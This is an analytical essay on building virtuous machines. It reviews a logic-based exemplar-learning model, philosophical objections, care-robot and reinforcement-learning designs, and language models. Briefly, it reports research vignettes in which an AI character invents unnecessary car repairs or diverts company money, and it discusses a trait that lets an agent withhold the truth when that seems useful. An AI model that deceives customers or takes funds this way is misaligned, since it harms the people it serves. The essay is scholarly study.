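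| P3 | *a* says that *y* is old |
| Background | The learner believes that another item, *u*, is old |
| Admire | *d* admires *a* |

From these and the definitions, Govindarajulu and colleagues report, *d* learns a form of honesty:

⟨ **B**(*d*, *t*, holds(*x*, *t*) ∧ ν(utter(*x*), *t*) > 0), utter(*x*) ⟩

The letter *x* now stands for any state of affairs. When *d* believes that *x* holds and that saying so has positive total utility, *d* says so. When asked about *u*, *d* correctly answers that it is old. The prover took 3.6 seconds.

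The result shows that the prover can derive a new act by someone else from a few observed acts, which a table of memorized answers about *x* and *y* could not do. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of the theory, because the simulation tested how the machine learns from an exemplar but not how it finds one. The programmers supplied *d*'s admiration for *a* as an input, and the machine did not calculate the utility of *a*'s answers, check whether *d* was pleased, or count occasions of admiration.

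The origin of the utility condition is also unclear. P2 and P3 contain only what *a* said, so a pattern drawn from them would not include a requirement of positive utility. The formal definition of generalization permits the addition, since "*x* holds and saying so does good" still implies "*x* holds", but nothing in the observations suggests it. The trait in the May version lacked this condition. The printed input also omits the utility of saying that *u* is old, although *d* needs a belief about that utility before the trait applies.

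With the condition, the trait does not require *d* to tell the truth when the total value of doing so is negative. Suppose hearing the truth about an old item is worth +1 a step to the buyer, while the lost sale is worth −2 a step to the seller. The total is −1 a step, so *d* need not tell the buyer. In other cases the condition is an improvement. If a man asks where the person he wants to kill is hiding, the trait from the May version would make the machine tell him, while the published one would let it keep silent.

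Neither trait is quite honesty. Both require true statements under certain conditions but don't forbid false ones, so an agent that called the same item both old and new would satisfy them. The paper's description of the simulation also includes questions about the items, but the printed formulas don't, so the trait would have *d* volunteer any fact that it believed would do some good.

The programmers probably supplied the answer about *u*. ShadowProver tests whether a given goal follows from its assumptions, so they would have entered the statement that *d* calls *u* old and asked for a proof. This is a reasonable way to test a theory, but a robot at a market stall would have to find the answer itself.

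The 3.6 seconds is hard to interpret because Govindarajulu and colleagues do not report what computer they used, or how the time grows with more agents, items or traits. In their later overview, they say they cannot compare the prover directly with others because no similar system exists for DCEC. They had also not yet proved that the algorithm finds every proof the rules allow. They report no contrasting runs, such as one in which *d* does not admire *a*, one in which *a* sometimes lies, or one in which the truth does harm. A few such runs would have been more informative than the time.

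### The published code and the admitted limits

In 2021 Stenseke wrote that only a handful of articles dealt with building artificial virtuous agents and that none of them provided "any implementation details". That claim is too strong, because the published AIES paper, which Stenseke cites, names the prover, prints the input and output, and links to a public release of the code. The December 2018 draft by Govindarajulu and colleagues had only the word "anonymized" in place of the link. The code matters because the printed formulas seem to contain errors. For instance, according to a comment beside P2 and P3, *d* observes the statements, but in the formulas *a* perceives them.

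A year later, Stenseke (2022) made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* states that no earlier work had described in detail how to build the core ideas of virtue ethics into a framework for perception and action that could operate in a moral environment. The honest seller does not meet that standard, because its perceptions were formulas that someone typed in and its action was the last line of a proof.

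Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their notion of learning "quite abstract" and say that more complex traits may need more sophisticated learning methods. They also planned to compare trait learning with existing work on how machines learn social norms.

They also name uncertainty as a gap, which they intended to fill with a system that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had developed in 2017 for part of DCEC. With degrees of belief, a learner could conclude that the seller who lies 97 times out of 100 is probably dishonest, instead of deriving two opposite traits. But the later overview still left uncertainty out of its core requirements for a logic of ethics, on the grounds that researchers had discussed it less.

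Finally, they wanted to apply the model to more realistic cases and build it into working robots. They had called the lack of formal examples and case studies a "bottleneck" in May 2018, and the published paper still has only one example, a market with two honest answers.

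## Whether imitation can produce virtue, and other designs

Govindarajulu and colleagues cite the philosopher Julia Annas, for whom copying is only the beginning of becoming virtuous. She compares the process to learning tennis or the piano, where the learner first adopts instructions without reflection and ends up acting on an understanding gained through experience. The 2019 formalization covers only the early part of this process, since its learner does not look for the exemplar's reasons for acting. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could get any further.

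### Practical wisdom

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that it could not. They start from Aristotle's distinction between natural and full virtue. People with natural virtue reliably react well and want to do the right thing. Full virtue adds practical wisdom, which they need when good habits do not settle what the right thing is. For the sake of argument, Groff and Symons grant that a machine could act as if it had natural virtue, which they call "nice teenager level morality". Their argument that it could go no higher has three premises:

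1. Full virtue requires practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom is neither following rules nor generalizing from earlier cases, because the circumstances in which people act are particular and keep changing. A wise person knows when to break a rule and what to do instead.
3. A machine can act only on rules that someone has coded or trained into it, or on generalizations from its training data.

It follows that a machine cannot have full virtue. On this view, the trouble with rules is that applying them takes wisdom, not that they would have to be too long. The rule "Do what a wise person would do" is short and correct, but only someone who is already wise can use it.

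Groff and Symons support the second premise with conflicts between values. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then get a chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to hear the band Primus, but would have to stay away overnight. Some adults would forgive you for going, while an adolescent might insist that you keep your promise. In medicine, respect for the individual patient can conflict with fairness across patients. Designers could train a machine on examples of both principles, but it would still need a way to decide which one to apply. If they used a third set of examples for that, the same question would arise about the third set.

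The argument applies to the 2019 formalization, whose learner acquires traits by generalizing and cannot choose between traits that conflict. Govindarajulu and colleagues did not claim to have captured practical wisdom. In Aristotle's terms, their machine learns at most natural virtue, without the feelings that belong to it.

The argument is less convincing about machines in general. Stenseke thinks conflicts between virtues are not a serious problem, because designers can compare the virtues' strengths, rank them, or train a network on labelled cases. Groff and Symons could fairly reply that none of this makes the ranking correct. But people also need some way to tell whether respect or fairness matters more, so the regress could arise for them too. Groff and Symons write that wise people can tell because they have practical wisdom "by stipulation", but this defines a wise person without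 explaining how anyone becomes one or why a machine could not.

Stenseke also gives a reason to doubt the third premise. A neuron follows a simple rule, firing fully or not at all, yet a brain made of 86 billion neurons does things that no such rule describes. A large artificial network might do the same. Groff and Symons could answer that the network's behaviour still depends in a regular way on its input and training. But if that rules out wisdom, anyone who thinks human brains work in a regular way must deny that humans are wise. Groff and Symons accept something close to this, since they hold that practical wisdom is a power that can't be described in terms of regular sequences, and that people who believe in it must give up any metaphysics built on such sequences. Their conclusion about machines therefore depends on a disputed view of causation.

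### The functionalist reply

Functionalists reply that a machine doesn't need everything Aristotle asked of people, as long as its dispositions play the right role. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, use "moral" the way AI researchers use "intelligent". They call a machine moral for all practical purposes if it imitates human moral behaviour so well that someone dealing with it cannot tell the difference, a standard known as a moral Turing test.

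Stenseke ties virtue to a machine's role, so a companion robot for elderly people needs different virtues from a self-driving car. Neither needs consciousness or free will, and Stenseke accepts that the theory loses much of its human depth as a result. Mabaso (2020) makes a similar concession in the title *Robots are not ethical like people*, and aims for robots that meet a community's expectations of moral behaviour in everyday settings.

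Matching behaviour is too weak a standard by itself. A trader who is honest only for fear of being caught behaves like an honest one while the risk lasts, but would behave differently if the risk went away. Functionalists can therefore tell the two dispositions apart without asking about feelings, provided they test for such changes. Fitting a role is not enough either, since a machine built to sell worthless insurance could have every trait its role requires. Stenseke answers that ethical debate should settle which roles machines may take on. This is sensible, but it means that some moral judgement has to come before the virtues.

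Gamez, Shank, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial virtue*, tested whether people would see character in a machine at all. They wrote 15 short scenarios, three each about truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. The main character, JD, was either an AI or a human and behaved well or badly. In one scenario, JD assesses cars at a repair shop and either reports only the necessary repairs or invents some. Participants attributed virtue and vice to the AI, but more weakly than to a human who did the same thing.

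Shank, North and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in two further experiments, with 613 and 584 participants. Participants' beliefs about JD's mind helped to explain the gap, and beliefs about whether JD could feel explained more of it than beliefs about whether JD could think and plan. Some of the 2020 scenarios are also hard to imagine with a program in the main role. In one, an AI moves a company's surplus into its own private accounts, and participants may have judged it less harshly because they doubted that an AI could want money. These experiments measured how people see machines, which matters for how people will treat machines but does not settle whether a machine has a virtue.

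Language models have since done well on written versions of the moral Turing test. In a survey described in PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, Aharoni and colleagues gave 286 US adults ten pairs of answers about why certain actions were right or wrong, with one answer in each pair written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4. Before participants learned that an AI had written some of the answers, they rated the AI's as more virtuous and trustworthy, according to The Psychologist. In the experiments of *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants distinguished models' justifications from people's more often than chance, but less than 75 percent of the time. Both studies tested what models write about actions. Someone can explain honesty well and still lie, so functionalists would need evidence about what the models do.

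### Predictability and a robot with adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, object that designs based only on learning and habit lose the consistency and predictability of a virtuous person. They count the model by Govindarajulu and colleagues among these designs. If they are right, the model lacks the qualities that motivated it. But their example is a neural network that is trained on the behaviour of care workers and may act inconsistently even in situations from its training data.

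A theorem prover does not have this fault. Given the same formulas and enough time, it reaches the same conclusions. The objection still applies in a different way, because what the robot learns depends on whom it observes. Two copies of the same robot could pick up different habits in different shops. An engineer with a list of the formulas could foresee how each would behave, but a customer could not.

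Ramanayake and Nallur's own design is a simulated robot that reminds elderly residents to take their medicine. The hard case comes when a resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the dose. The robot can alert a care worker, which protects the resident's health but overrides their choice. It can also just record the missed dose, or remind them again. A fixed rule requires it to alert the care worker, and it may break the rule only if two conditions hold:

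- **Expert opinion.** The robot looks up the most similar cases in a store of judgements by a care practitioner with over ten years' experience, and these support breaking the rule.
- **Character.** The expected effects on the resident's autonomy and wellbeing, and the risk involved, are within limits set by the robot's character. This consists of three adjustable numbers, for how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing, and how willing it is to take risks.

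Ramanayake and Nallur tried four robot characters in six cases, varying the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. All four alerted the care worker when the medicine was vital, such as insulin, or when the resident had already missed two doses of a moderately important one. They differed when less was at stake. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, a robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the missed dose. One that valued autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding the resident, and one that put wellbeing first eventually alerted the care worker.

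Two ethicists rated all 24 outcomes from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings average 4.1, and only one is below 3, for a robot that kept pressing a resident to take an unimportant medicine. The high ratings are weak evidence that the robots have good character, because Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take each robot's settings into account. One ethicist, for example, gave middling ratings to two robots set to favor autonomy because they followed the expert's opinion, when he or she had expected robots with such extreme characters to overrule it.

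Even so, the design can settle a conflict between values, which the 2019 trait rule cannot, and it records which past cases influenced its decision. The drawback is that whoever runs the care home chooses the robot's character, and nothing in the design ensures that they choose a good one.

### Learning from rewards

Several other designs replace logic with reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring a reward. Berberich and Diepold proposed one such design in June 2018, a month after the first version of the logical proposal. In their design, moral reward would come from people's reactions, the machine's reflection on its own past actions, and the observation of exemplars. According to Stenseke's summary, the machine would learn from exemplars by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour.

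In Govindarajulu and colleagues' formalization, the learner copies what exemplars do, but its designers supply the values. Inverse reinforcement learning could instead estimate the values from the exemplars' behavior. It would still have trouble identifying motives, because a donor who feeds a family for show may act just like one who cares about them. Berberich and Diepold did not build a machine that learns this way. They argued that a machine with the virtue of temperance would not seek limitless self-improvement, so humans would not lose control of it. That may be true, but designers would first need to know how to make a machine temperate.

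Mabaso's thesis, which also builds on exemplarism, deals with the uncertainty that Govindarajulu and colleagues left out. Its example is a robot teacher that can, among other actions, reprimand a pupil. Mabaso models the robot's choices as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a machine cannot directly observe the true state of its surroundings. The machine gives each possible state a probability, updates these probabilities using its sensors, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, though someone still has to decide what the rewards are. Such a teacher could respond differently to a pupil who has probably cheated and one who has certainly cheated.

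Stenseke went furthest in building and testing virtuous agents. In the 2022 simulation, 100 agents live on an island and have to cross bridges to find food. They sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless another agent risks its life to save them. They can also ask each other where the food is or beg for some of it. Each agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), each represented by a number from −1 to +1. After responding to another agent, an agent strengthens or weakens the relevant virtue depending on whether the action increased its "flourishing".

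Stenseke tried different definitions of flourishing. Selfish agents valued only their own food and safety, a second group valued receiving praise and avoiding blame, and a third had a mixture of selfish and selfless preferences. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, meaning an agent that had the same definition of flourishing and had achieved more of it. The table gives the death rate after 1,000 cycles, averaged over ten runs.

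| Definition of flourishing | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Copying exemplars clearly made things worse among selfish agents, whose exemplars were the most successful egoists. It helped only the mixed group, where it lowered the death rate by about 2 percent. This is a warning for any theory based on exemplars, because imitation spread whatever the agents already counted as success and cannot correct a bad standard for choosing whom to imitate.

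The praise-seekers did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, partly because praise encouraged them to make reckless rescues and give away food they needed. Stenseke acknowledges that the death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that leaves out values such as justice and equality. Stenseke called the 2019 model consequentialist, and the same objection applies to Stenseke's own model. Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while character produces the actions, and Govindarajulu and colleagues could make much the same reply about their own learner.

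Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, offer a research plan and report no experiment. They accept that exemplars will be imperfect. A learner might start from human demonstrations or simple programmed teachers that give only rough guidance, and then refine what it has learned by interacting with others. It would have a separate reward for each value, so that a gain in efficiency could not hide a loss of fairness. The plan also includes an existing method that keeps a learner close to a model of virtuous behaviour by having it maximize:

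*J* = E[*R*] − λ*L*

Here E[*R*] is the expected reward from the task, *L* measures how far the learner's choices differ from the virtuous model's, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, based on the game *Papers, Please*, the learner chose the honest action more often as λ increased. But if λ is very large, the learner copies the model and may do its task badly.

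The most valuable part of Ghasemi and Crowley's plan is a test of whether a trained machine's good habits persist when researchers change its incentives or partners. This would distinguish the honest trader from the one who fears being caught, and they could apply the test to any of these designs, including the logical one.

### Virtue from a few examples

Govindarajulu and colleagues now seem to have been wrong to doubt that statistical methods could learn a virtue from very few examples. Large language models can pick up a new pattern from two or three examples in a prompt, and a short description of a character often changes how they respond. If a current chatbot were shown the honest seller's two answers and told that a third item is old, it would have no trouble saying that the item is old.

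A language model can pick up honest behavior from a few examples because its developers have already trained it on a vast amount of text, much of it related to honesty. The examples mostly determine which of many familiar patterns it follows. But the theorem prover also started with more than examples, since its programmers typed in the definitions and the learner's admiration for the seller. People bring years of upbringing to each new exemplar. So neither the prover nor a human is a clear case of learning a virtue from a few examples alone.

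Groff and Symons have a different worry about language models, which they illustrate with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022. Its developers trained it to follow rules, such as not lying and avoiding conspiracy theories. According to Groff and Symons, it learned to avoid whatever resembled the conspiracy theories in its training examples, without having a definition of one, and it could not decide between conflicting rules. They expect such systems to be conformist. That is a reasonable criticism of Sparrow, but newer chatbots can discuss why a rule should give way in a particular case. Tests of behaviour could show whether they also act well when values conflict, regardless of one's metaphysical views.

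Logic still has the advantage that people can inspect the proof. If the 2019 learner failed to tell a buyer that an item was old, an engineer could trace this to the condition that telling the truth must have positive utility, and remove that condition. A language model can explain its behaviour too, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe what caused the behaviour.

However, a proof guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the formulas, and the formulas may misdescribe the exemplar. In 2019 people had to write them by hand. Language models could now write many of them, with people checking the formulas and a prover drawing the conclusions. This would combine the model's broad knowledge with reasoning that others can verify, though a mistranslated observation could still teach the machine the wrong habit.
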